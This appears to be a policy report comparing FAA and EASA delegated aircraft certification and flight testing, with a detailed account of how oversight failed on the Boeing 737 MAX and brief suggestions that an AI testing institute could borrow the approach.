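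The team calculates the minimum number of checks for each delegated function by multiplying how serious an error would be by how likely it is. It estimates the likelihood from the number of corrective actions the company hasn't completed, giving extra weight to systemic problems. This is sensible if the FAA is finding the problems. But if many of them come from the company's own audits, a company that searches hard for its mistakes could get more checks than one that doesn't look.

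The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) lists 74 active ODAs and one suspended ODA in July 2025. The agency's 2024 scorecard showed lower performance and more findings of non-compliance, although a new rating scale may explain part of the fall. FAA staff were also more involved in ODA projects than before. The same presentation listed human factors, system safety analysis and cybersecurity under the heading "Expanding Delegation". These subjects are among the hardest to assess with a numerical test, and the falling scores weaken the case for delegating more of them.

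### What the FAA keeps, and how it takes authority back

The FAA has no fixed list of tasks that it must do itself. In principle, as Downer describes it, the FAA writes the rules, designs the tests, reviews the criteria for analysing them and makes the final decision on compliance. When a commenter asked in 2005 for a list of functions that only government could perform, the FAA refused. The rule lets it delegate anything the statute allows.

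The work the FAA keeps for itself therefore depends mostly on policy, each company's manual and decisions on individual projects. Some policies limit the company's discretion. A manufacturer that changes an airliner must send the FAA an outline of the new and altered systems at the start of the process. If a change would materially alter safety-critical information, the company must classify it as major.

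Some items get no independent finding of compliance. An amendment to the previous ODA order allowed FAA design approvals to be based on the applicant's own showing of compliance, without a specific approval from a unit member. For those items, there is almost no distinction between showing compliance and finding it.

The FAA can suspend or withdraw an ODA at any time and for any reason, and the company, unlike the holder of an ordinary FAA certificate, can't appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. Each ODA also expires, so the agency has to decide periodically whether to renew it. Companies had 12 months to submit manuals that matched Order 8100.15C and could face suspension if they didn't. The FAA's teams have 15 months to approve the manuals, which gives them until the start of January 2027, counting from the date of issue.

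These powers are strong but hard to use against a large manufacturer. If the FAA suspended a company whose unit made most of the findings on a new airliner, it would have to make those findings itself or let the project stop. It delegated the work because it lacked the people to do it. Taking back a single function or removing one unit member is a more credible threat.

### Flight tests can be delegated too

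The FAA can delegate even the flight testing done for certification. Its flight-test safety rules cover certification flights by companies under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) and by two types of individual designee: test pilots, who fly the aircraft, and flight analysts. Part 183 expressly allows an ODA unit to include flight-test staff with the expertise to determine compliance.

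So in the stall example, a pilot employed by the manufacturer could fly even the official test. The flights still need a Type Inspection Authorization, and the company's manual must include a process for managing flight-test risk. The FAA's *4040.26C Notification Letter* describes accepting the risk of a test flight as "an inherent responsibility of FAA flight test managers".

### EASA approves the organisation

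EASA requires a manufacturer that designs airliners to hold a design organisation approval, which certifies that it has the people, procedures and internal checks to design aircraft properly. The approval gives the company certain privileges, such as approving minor changes to its own designs. The company exercises these privileges on its own authority, not as EASA's representative.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) widened these privileges. It lets an approved company also certify some major changes, if they involve little novelty and the company has done similar work well under EASA's supervision.

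For everything else, EASA sets its level of involvement. The applicant breaks the project into groups of related compliance work, called compliance demonstration items, and proposes how much EASA should check of each. EASA then makes the decision. The British version of the rule, the CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, lists the four things a regulator has to consider:

- how novel the project is, including for the organisation doing it
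- how complex the design or the proof of compliance is
- how critical the design is to safety
- how well the company has performed in that field, and how experienced it is.

Novelty, complexity and the company's performance determine how likely it is that the company has missed a rule, and criticality measures how bad the result could be. The regulator combines the two into a risk, as the CAA's guidance document *AMC 21.B.100(a) and 21.A.15(b)(6)* explains. According to the training company Sassofia (2021), each item is rated as novel or not, complex or not, and critical or not, and the company's performance is rated as low, medium or high. EASA said in its *Proposed CM-21.A/21.B-001 Issue 01* that it had not weighted the factors, in order to keep the process simple.

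Under an early draft, a company's record could affect how much of its work the regulator checked. EASA (2012) sketched a grid with three outcomes for each item: check it, check a sample, or check nothing. The regulator would have checked nothing when the best-rated companies did familiar work that wasn't critical.

The American and European systems are quite different on paper. An ODA unit member makes a finding on the FAA's behalf, whereas an approved European company makes its own declaration and EASA decides whether to verify it. In 2003 Congress told the FAA to introduce certificates for design organisations, which would have been closer to the European model, but the ODA programme that followed two years later was based on delegation.

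In practice the gap is smaller. Both regulators rely on the company's engineers for most of the checking and now use the company's record to decide how closely to watch it. EU rules also require a design organisation to have its compliance work checked by people who didn't produce it, so a European engineer who does this checking may have much the same job as an American unit member, with the same kind of employer and the same schedule pressure.

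The biggest remaining difference between the FAA and EASA is who gets the regulator's attention. The FAA approves individual unit members for type-certificate work and gives some of them an adviser, so an engineer under pressure has a named contact in government. EASA has the clearer public method for deciding which work to check. A government AI institute short of time could adopt that method now, because it needs no legal power to prioritize its tests by novelty, complexity, criticality and the developer's record. Almost every frontier model is novel and complex, so the institute's priorities would depend mostly on criticality and the developer's record.

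### Two changes to an airliner

Suppose a manufacturer wants to change the seat-cover fabric on an airliner already in service and add software that automatically pushes the nose down when the aircraft gets close to a stall.

The fabric has to resist fire, so the company burns samples under standard conditions and compares the results with a published limit. In the United States, a unit member with authority for burn tests reviews the report and signs, and the FAA may never look at that particular fabric. In Europe, an approved company would treat this as a minor change and approve it under its own privilege. According to the CAA's *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI) in projects*, the regulator normally hears about a minor change in advance only if the company has no design approval or the change goes beyond what its approval covers.

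Both systems handle this well. The test is cheap and familiar, the limit is a number, and a government engineer would add very little.

The software is much harder to assess. It can move the aircraft without the pilot asking, so it could cause a crash if it acted on data from a faulty sensor. Somebody has to examine how it can fail, how pilots react when it does, and how the aircraft handles with it on and off.

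In the United States, the company would almost certainly have to classify the change as major and describe it to the FAA at the start. The FAA would then decide which findings to keep for itself. It would have good reason to keep those on the failure analysis and the pilots' reactions, and to fly some of the tests itself, but no general rule requires it to keep all of this work. Unit members could sign the remaining findings.

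In Europe, the 2019 privilege wouldn't apply, because the change is too novel. EASA would rate the work item by item. It would probably rate the failure analysis as novel, complex and critical, and would check it closely even if the company had an excellent record. The handling tests would probably count as critical too, since Sassofia notes that a missed handling problem can be critical when it relates to the airworthiness rules. If EASA had already approved the computer running the software, it might not check the computer again.

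| Change | United States, under an ODA | European Union, with a design organisation approval |
|---|---|---|
| New seat fabric | A unit member reviews the burn test and signs | The company approves the change itself |
| New software that lowers the nose near a stall | The FAA chooses which findings to keep, and unit members can sign the others | EASA sets its involvement for each item and checks the novel, critical ones closely |

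Both systems are vulnerable because the company describes the change first. Suppose it says the software is a small extension of an existing system, rarely operates and moves the tail only slightly. An FAA engineer who accepted that description might delegate the failure analysis, and an EASA engineer might rate the software as neither novel nor critical. Something close to this happened on the 737 MAX, where the FAA delegated more of the work on a flight-control function before it understood how powerful the function had become.

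The best protection is to make the classification provisional. If the software's authority over the tail doubles halfway through the project, the company should have to report the change the same week, and the regulator should reconsider who checks the software. This requires regulators who know enough engineering to recognise when a description no longer fits the aircraft, so Downer's second-order regulation can't replace engineers who understand the machine.

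## How government test pilots fly certification tests

The FAA's own test pilots fly only a small share of the tests for an airliner's type certificate. They check a selection of the manufacturer's results and judge things that instruments can't measure, such as whether an ordinary airline crew could cope with a failure.

One example is the test for minimum control speed. When one engine of a twin-engined airliner fails, the other pushes the nose to one side, and the pilot keeps the aircraft straight with the rudder, which loses force as the aircraft slows. In the test, the crew cuts the power on one engine and slows down until the pilot can only just hold the aircraft straight. This is the minimum control speed, below which the crew can lose control.

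### The company flies first

The rule on flight tests is 14 CFR 21.35. *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2025), a lesson from ARSA, a trade association for aircraft repair companies, reprints it in full. Before the official tests, the applicant must show that the aircraft meets the structural rules and has passed the necessary ground tests. The applicant must also send the FAA a report of its own flight tests, and for an airliner the company's test pilot must sign that report. The small primary-category aeroplane in the stall example is exempt from 21.35.

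So the company's pilot measures the minimum control speed first and signs for the result, say 108 knots. The company goes first partly to protect government employees. According to the FAA's certification order, the main concern behind the flight-test rules was to avoid exposing FAA crews to undue hazards. But the FAA can watch the first attempt at a ground test, such as burning a fabric sample or dropping a landing gear.

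The company's research and development flights don't count toward certification. Results from flights made before the FAA inspected the aircraft can be valid only if the company flew an essentially identical aircraft and made no significant changes before the inspection.

The rule also requires the company to halt the official tests if its own test pilot is "unable or unwilling" to fly one of them, or if it finds a problem that would make further test data meaningless or further flying too dangerous. It can't resume until it shows that it has taken corrective action. The law therefore backs a company test pilot who refuses to fly, even when the refusal delays an expensive project.

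### From the report to the official flights

FAA flight-test staff repeat some of the company's tests to validate its whole package of data. The company can't be certain in advance which results the FAA will check, so it has reason to be careful with all of them.

The FAA issues the Type Inspection Authorization once the technical data suggest that the aircraft will meet the rules. It can issue it in stages, so that crews establish the aircraft is basically safe before they fly riskier tests.

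Inspectors check the aircraft while the company builds it, again when it is complete, and throughout the flight programme. They also check the ballast that sets its weight and balance. In the control-speed test, a centre of gravity too far forward would give the rudder extra leverage and make the result look better than it should.

Before each flight, the FAA and the company agree on a written list of manoeuvres and the rule each one tests. Afterwards, the crew holds a debriefing, the FAA analyses the data, and its staff record the findings in a Type Inspection Report. If the aircraft doesn't meet a rule, the FAA tells the company in writing which item failed and which regulation applies.

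Most aircraft types must also complete at least 150 hours of ordinary flying to show that the aircraft and its equipment work reliably. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft.

### Who is in the cockpit

Section 21.35 requires the applicant to "make" the official tests that the FAA finds necessary, so the company's pilot is normally in command even on those flights. The company's pilot remains responsible for the aircraft when the FAA's pilot has the controls. The exception is an aircraft with only one seat.

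*FAA Flight Test Responsibilities, Procedures, and Training*, an order for FAA test crews (FAA, 2005), requires an FAA pilot or a delegated one to sit in a pilot's seat for any test of performance, handling, aircraft systems or the way pilots work with the cockpit. For other tests, that pilot can watch from elsewhere in the cockpit. Either the company's pilot or the FAA's can end a test at any time.

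Since a delegated pilot can take that seat, an official flight may carry no government employee. Even the FAA's record of certification flight time can include tests that its pilots only watched. An "official flight test" is therefore one that the FAA authorised and whose result it will use, whether or not an FAA pilot flew it.

Under the 2005 order, a new FAA test pilot must pass a formal flight-test course within a year of starting flight-test duty, and one who fails can lose the assignment. After that, test pilots must take a refresher course every four years, complete flight training every year and fly at least 100 hours a year. They also train for survival after a crash and for the effects of high altitude. They take a course on managing delegation as well, because they oversee the delegated pilots.

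The FAA's lead pilot on an airliner project needs a type rating (a licence endorsement for a particular model) for that airliner or one of similar size and complexity. The requirement is looser for narrower jobs. For example, a pilot who knows collision-avoidance systems and is rated on another heavy jet can test a new collision-avoidance unit in a Boeing 777 without a 777 rating. The manufacturer usually gives the FAA's pilots their first training on a new type because nobody else has one to fly.

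The order also lets supervisors waive training requirements, for example when the budget won't cover them, and the pilot can keep testing under the conditions in the waiver. So some FAA test pilots may not have everything on the list.

European licensing law requires pilots to hold a separate qualification, the flight test rating, to command the more demanding test flights on an airliner. This requirement also covers manufacturers' pilots.

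### One flight for two purposes

Sometimes the FAA joins the company's own test instead of repeating it. In this arrangement, called concurrent testing, the company shows compliance and the FAA gathers its evidence on the same flight.

The FAA allows this in "certain unique cases" and gives two kinds of example. One is a low-risk test that the aircraft will very probably pass, such as a check of newly installed electronics. The other is a test that is impractical to repeat, such as the minimum control speed test or the maximum brake energy test. In the brake test, the crew stops the aircraft from high speed and may set the wheels on fire.

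The aircraft must have flown before, and the company's report must show that it is airworthy and safe to operate. But the report can't include results for the concurrent test, because nobody has flown that test yet.

The FAA loses some independence when its pilot and the company's pilot fly a test together. Suppose they flew separately, and the company's pilot measured a minimum control speed of 108 knots in March, while the FAA's pilot measured 113 knots in June. The gap would be a sign of a possible error. Perhaps an airspeed instrument was out of calibration, or the company's pilot banked the aircraft more steeply than the rules allow, which lowers the measured speed. If they flew together, they would have only one measurement, and both would be relying on the same instrument, even if it was faulty.

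Concurrent testing also makes the roles of the applicant and the FAA less distinct. The applicant is supposed to show compliance and the FAA to find it, but the FAA's order describes the agency as "jointly determining compliance with the applicant". An FAA pilot who helped plan and fly a test may also be slower to question it than one who only reads the results.

Flying a dangerous test once, with an FAA pilot on board, is still a good trade. It is safer than flying the test twice, and the pilot learns more than from only reading a report. Convenience is a weaker reason to skip the repeat. A test that is cheap, safe and likely to succeed is easy to repeat, although skipping the repeat probably does little harm.

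### Deciding whether a test is too dangerous

Crews on certification flights deliberately do things that airline pilots try to avoid. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (Order 4040.26C, 2021) sets out how to decide whether a test is safe enough to fly. Both FAA crews and delegated pilots must follow it.

The team starts by listing what could go wrong, why, and what would happen next. It then rates the probability and the severity, and combines the two. The order gives this sample grid:

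| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: death or loss of the aircraft | Avoid | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous: serious injury or significant damage | Avoid | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Major: slight injury or minor damage | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
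| No safety effect | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The order uses the control-speed test as an example. The hazard is loss of control, perhaps from a stall at low altitude, which could crash the aircraft and kill the crew. The sample plan rates the likelihood as occasional and the severity as catastrophic, so the risk is high.

The team then adds mitigations, which are steps that make the accident less likely or less severe. For this test, these include setting a minimum altitude, flying with the smallest possible crew, and testing the aircraft's stall behaviour beforehand. If the pilot still loses control, the plan is to lower the nose, gain speed and reduce power on the working engine.

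The risk rating determines who can approve the plan. The project's own pilot or engineer can approve a low-risk test. A medium-risk test needs approval from a flight safety officer, or from another FAA test pilot or engineer who did not help write the plan. A high-risk test needs approval from a flight-test manager, and a manager who intends to fly it has to get approval from another manager.

These levels depend on how risky the test would be without precautions. Otherwise a team could write an optimistic list of precautions, declare the test low-risk and approve it itself.

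However, an accident that would kill the crew counts as low-risk on the grid if the team calls it improbable, and these probability ratings are subjective, according to the order. An overconfident team could therefore still approve its own plan. For medium and high risks, the order's preferred method is a meeting that includes people from outside the project, because they often notice hazards that the team has missed.

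FAA managers must separately accept whatever risk remains before their own crews fly. During the flight, the crew can change the test only if the change stays within the approved plan, adds no risk and everyone agrees to it. Anyone in the air or on the ground can stop the test. If the risk is greater than the team thought, the crew must stop that test until the team has reassessed the risk.

Much of this would apply to AI testing, which can also harm people outside the test. The most useful part is probably the requirement that someone outside the team approve the riskier experiments.

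### The 737 MAX return to service

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 after its second crash. In both accidents, a faulty sensor had caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing redesigned the software, and the FAA made every compliance finding on the MCAS changes itself.

Boeing did nearly all the testing even when the FAA gave the 737 MAX what it called an "unprecedented level of review". In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020) counted about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, and more than 4,000 hours of company tests that it analysed. Most of the more than 60,000 hours that FAA staff spent on the project must have gone into documents and analysis.

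In June 2019 Boeing announced that the FAA had raised a further problem after simulator sessions. News reports credited the agency's test pilots with the discovery, but the FAA's final report credits a review of the system safety analysis by Boeing and the FAA.

Both accounts could be true. The analysis identified a very unlikely failure in a flight control computer, such as a fault in one chip, that could move the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail. The aircraft would then be safe only if the pilots responded in time. Engineers can identify such a fault through analysis, but they need pilots in a simulator to learn how quickly a crew would recognise it.

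The FAA decided that safety should not depend on how quickly the pilots reacted. Boeing changed the design so that the aircraft's two flight control computers ran at the same time, with a monitor that could detect and shut down a false command to the stabiliser. Testers finished the first round of failure tests on this design in November 2019 and the last on 13 August 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

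Boeing also made MCAS compare two sensors and ignore them if their readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version could act only once each time the nose rose too high, and it could no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter with the control column. These changes came mainly from studying the accidents.

In December 2019, four airline crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico flew the new design in a simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven failures, including a sensor that broke off just after the aircraft began to lift its nose for take-off. Nobody told them what to do, because the aim was to see how they would use the cockpit in a realistic emergency. FAA specialists helped plan and run the sessions, and European and Canadian officials watched.

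FAA and Boeing crews flew the certification tests from 29 June to 1 July 2020. The FAA's pilots had to confirm that the new system worked as intended, and that a crew could keep flying and land safely if MCAS and the wider speed-trim system failed completely.

The FAA's report describes two other sets of flight tests. In one, crews stalled the aircraft with MCAS working and with it off. In the other, FAA crews checked whether a pilot could turn the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser, after the worst failures in the safety analysis. The aircraft passed, and the FAA recorded every condition flown in the certification tests as satisfactory.

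The agency's head, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft for two hours on 30 September. The timeline lists this as a familiarisation flight, separate from the certification tests. It may have reassured passengers, but the design approval didn't depend on it.

The most revealing FAA test was probably a much smaller one involving a circuit breaker. The stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, but a faulty sensor could set it off falsely and keep it going. Foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker.

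Six FAA pilots, between 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall, tried pulling the breaker in simulators. With the agency's other evaluators, they ran 42 test cases over 15.5 hours of simulated flight. The crews eventually managed to pull it, but they couldn't do so with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened, and it took too much attention away from flying. One pilot had to get out of his seat. The FAA left the step out of its checklist.

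EASA also flew its own tests of the 737 Max. The travel site FlyerTalk reported that EASA's simulator sessions began at London Gatwick on 1 September 2020 and that its flights ran from 7 to 11 September. EASA flew in Vancouver because of pandemic travel restrictions. AIN's *EASA Completes 737 Max Tests* (2020) reports that Canada's regulator had finished its own flights in late August.

When EASA cleared the Boeing 737 Max in January 2021, its director, Patrick Ky, said the agency had worked "in full independence of Boeing or the Federal Aviation Administration" (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021). EASA's judgement was independent, but its evidence was less so. The European and Canadian flights were partly a check on data from the FAA's flights, and the FAA noted that all the regulators reviewed identical data from Boeing.

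EASA still disagreed with the FAA about the stick shaker. Instead of adopting the FAA's directive on returning the aircraft to service, EASA (2021) issued its own, and its heading includes the stick shaker's circuit breaker. European rules let pilots pull the breaker to stop a false warning. Both agencies agreed that the noise was a distraction, but they weighed it differently against the difficulty of reaching the breaker.

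| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Boeing announces that the FAA has raised a further problem |
| November 2019 | First failure tests of the two-computer design end |
| December 2019 | Four airline crews fly simulated failures |
| 29 June to 1 July 2020 | FAA certification flights |
| 13 August 2020 | Last failure tests of the two-computer design end |
| Late August 2020 | Canadian flights end |
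| 7 to 11 September 2020 | EASA flights |
| 17 November 2020 | The FAA approves the new design |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its grounding order |
| 27 January 2021 | EASA clears the aircraft |

### What a government pilot can and can't find

The FAA tested whether pilots could reach the circuit breaker by strapping pilots of different heights into the seats and giving them an emergency to handle at the same time. It learned far more this way than it could have from a drawing of the breaker's position or from Boeing's calculation of whether an average arm would reach it.

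A pilot's judgement can also determine what the manufacturer has to build. The FAA rated a false stick-shaker warning as "major", meaning it made the crew's job harder without stopping them from doing it. If the agency had rated it "hazardous", the next level up, Boeing would have had to provide a way to silence the warning. The FAA based its rating on simulator sessions with its own and Boeing's pilots, the tests with airline crews, and the record of similar failures on older 737s. No instrument measures the difference between "major" and "hazardous", so it helps if some of the people judging it don't work for the company that would pay for the change.

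Government pilots can also choose a more demanding test. If the company's control-speed result looks too good, the FAA can repeat the test with the centre of gravity further back. This power is useful even if the FAA rarely uses it, because the company has to prepare for such a test.

The FAA's test pilots are only partly independent of the company. The company supplies the aircraft, usually trains them to fly it, and has its own pilot in command. They can disagree with the company about what they saw, but they rely on it for much of what they know about the aircraft.

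Test pilots cannot check everything in flight. Boeing could not safely fly certain stalls in the redesigned MAX, because the aircraft would have had to be very light and close to the ground, so it used analysis instead. The review also found that some of the stabiliser's wires ran too close together, so a short circuit could have moved the stabiliser. A pilot could have flown the aircraft for years without noticing this fault. Boeing rerouted wires in 12 areas.

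A pilot also can't test a function that the company hasn't disclosed, or one that has become more powerful since the company described it. MCAS was especially hard to notice from the cockpit because it was meant to make the controls feel the way the rules require, so the aircraft felt normal when it worked. A test pilot would have had to feed MCAS a false sensor reading and let it act repeatedly to discover the danger in the original design. A pilot who didn't know what MCAS could do had little reason to try that.

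## How delegated certification failed on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for approval in 2012 and got it in March 2017, 19 months before the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

The investigations partly support the view that the 737 MAX crashes happened because the FAA let Boeing check its own work. They also found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about dangers, but that this information didn't reach the agency.

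### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS was software in the flight control computer that moved the horizontal stabiliser without any command from the pilots, pushing the nose down when it pointed too high relative to the oncoming air.

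Two sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, measured this angle, called the angle of attack, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one of them. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. It could then reset and push the nose down again, and the FAA later listed this repeated activation among the main faults in the design.

The most detailed technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from a team drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Boeing first designed MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules in tightening turns at high speed. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 had a version of it. The review team disagreed because the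 MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it went wrong. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing used the same four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

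The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies that supported the FAA's numbers for pilot response times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found that they took much longer to respond, even when they expected something to go wrong.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". In 10 seconds, at the same rate of movement, MCAS would move the stabilizer more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.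 Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to.

Boeing's probability calculations also made the safety requirement easier to meet. Boeing rated one type of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the system's own failure probability by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, which allowed the system a failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this approach non-standard because the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which handling tests to fly.

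### The 2016 redesign

During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a change that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed.

Hours after deciding to redesign MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

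Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS stopped at Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, but Boeing did not redo the assessment because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

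A separate analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. Boeing examined only what it considered the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated this case as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it missed the simpler case of one sensor giving false readings, which MCAS had made far more dangerous.

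Even Teal, who had approved MCAS, told congressional staff that he hadn't known it used a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had produced the "catastrophic" simulator result. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The plane landed safely. The captain entered several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

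The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the FAA ordered airlines to give MAX pilots a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

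Poor maintenance can't explain why one sensor could bring down an airliner, although some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. It may help explain why a sensor gave false readings, since Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the Lion Air sensor repair showed a different aircraft. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207, but airlines employ new pilots, and a safe airliner has to allow for them.

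### What the FAA kept and what it handed over

An airliner project has dozens of certification plans, each setting out how the company will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules. Early in the MAX project, the FAA delegated the acceptance of about 40% of these plans to Boeing's ODA, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. By 2016 it had delegated 87%, including the flight-control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The two figures come from different investigations and may not measure exactly the same thing, but delegation clearly increased.

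The 87% figure is less damning given that designees were already doing at least 90% of the FAA's regulatory work in 1993. Delegating the plans themselves was more unusual, and the review team didn't think the practice was widespread at the FAA. An ODA unit member who approves a fabric burn test normally works to a plan that the FAA has accepted, but on much of the MAX project, Boeing's unit accepted the plan as well.

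The FAA also made the mistake of delegating to Boeing the system safety documents related to MCAS, which it had first kept for itself. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reported that the agency was concentrating on features it considered high-risk, such as the larger engines and the changes to the landing gear. MCAS got less attention because Boeing had presented it as a change to an existing function, the speed trim system, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

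Boeing had chosen that description deliberately. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's employees planned to describe it as an addition to speed trim instead. One of those who agreed was an ODA unit member, whom the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called an "authorized representative". The committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

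The rules made the omission easier. Because Boeing was changing an existing type, it had to show compliance mainly for the parts it changed and any parts those changes affected. It hadn't changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS didn't affect how they worked. But the sensors could affect MCAS, and the process gave nobody a clear reason to examine that effect.

In practice, Boeing's design teams assessed the safety of their own systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review couldn't identify an independent safety group at Boeing that coordinated this work. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment only when the official flight tests were about to begin, too late to influence the design. The assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

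### What the FAA's staff knew

In June 2020, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). It found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving pilot training did not (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The table combines this with the findings of the House committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

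| Danger | Who knew at Boeing | Who knew at the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond (2012) | Engineers, test pilots and at least four ODA unit members | Apparently nobody |
| A single sensor failure might set MCAS off (2015) | At least one unit member, who asked about it | Unclear, but the certification documents didn't make the sensor input plain |
| MCAS was stronger at low speed (March 2016) | The managers who approved it and the engineers who worked on it | Flight-test staff, but not key certification engineers |
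| MCAS could activate repeatedly (June 2016) | A unit member and other engineers, after a test flight | Apparently nobody |

After the June 2016 test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is close to what happened in both crashes. Boeing's test pilots and others dismissed the unit member's concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, and the unit member didn't take them to the FAA.

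Boeing had strengthened MCAS to pass the stall tests, so FAA pilots may well have flown the stronger version. But a normal stall test would have shown MCAS working as intended. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS, and that certification testing never identified the accident scenario. FAA pilots are therefore very unlikely to have experienced MCAS acting on a false sensor reading before the first crash.

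The certification engineers had little chance of finding the problem in Boeing's documents. Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several of them, many revised from documents for the previous 737. Some FAA staff had received briefings, but different groups heard different parts. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

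### Pressure on the people who signed

Unit members at Boeing acted with the FAA's authority, but Boeing controlled their careers. Two surveys give some idea of how this felt inside Boeing and the FAA. Boeing ran the first in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave it to Congress. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, ran the second for the FAA, and its draft report dates from February 2020.

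| Who answered | What they reported | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's ODA unit members | They perceived "undue pressure" | 39% |
| Boeing's ODA unit members | They worried about consequences if they reported it | 29% |
| FAA aviation safety staff | They believed safety concerns would not be addressed | 49% |
| FAA aviation safety staff | The FAA delegated too many certification activities | 43% |
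| FAA aviation safety staff | Fear of retribution was one reason colleagues didn't report safety issues | 34% |

These shares cover only the people who replied, and they may not have been typical. People with a grievance might have been more likely to answer, and frightened people less likely. The Boeing survey also doesn't show that pressure changed any particular finding on MCAS. But a system that depends on unit members speaking up has a problem if more than a quarter of those who answer are worried about doing so.

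FAA staff who interviewed Boeing's unit members also reported undue pressure on them and required Boeing to correct it. Concerns at several Boeing sites led the FAA to take formal compliance action in November 2018, according to FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* (2020). Boeing later settled two cases for $1.21 million. Both included allegations of undue pressure on unit members or interference with their work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

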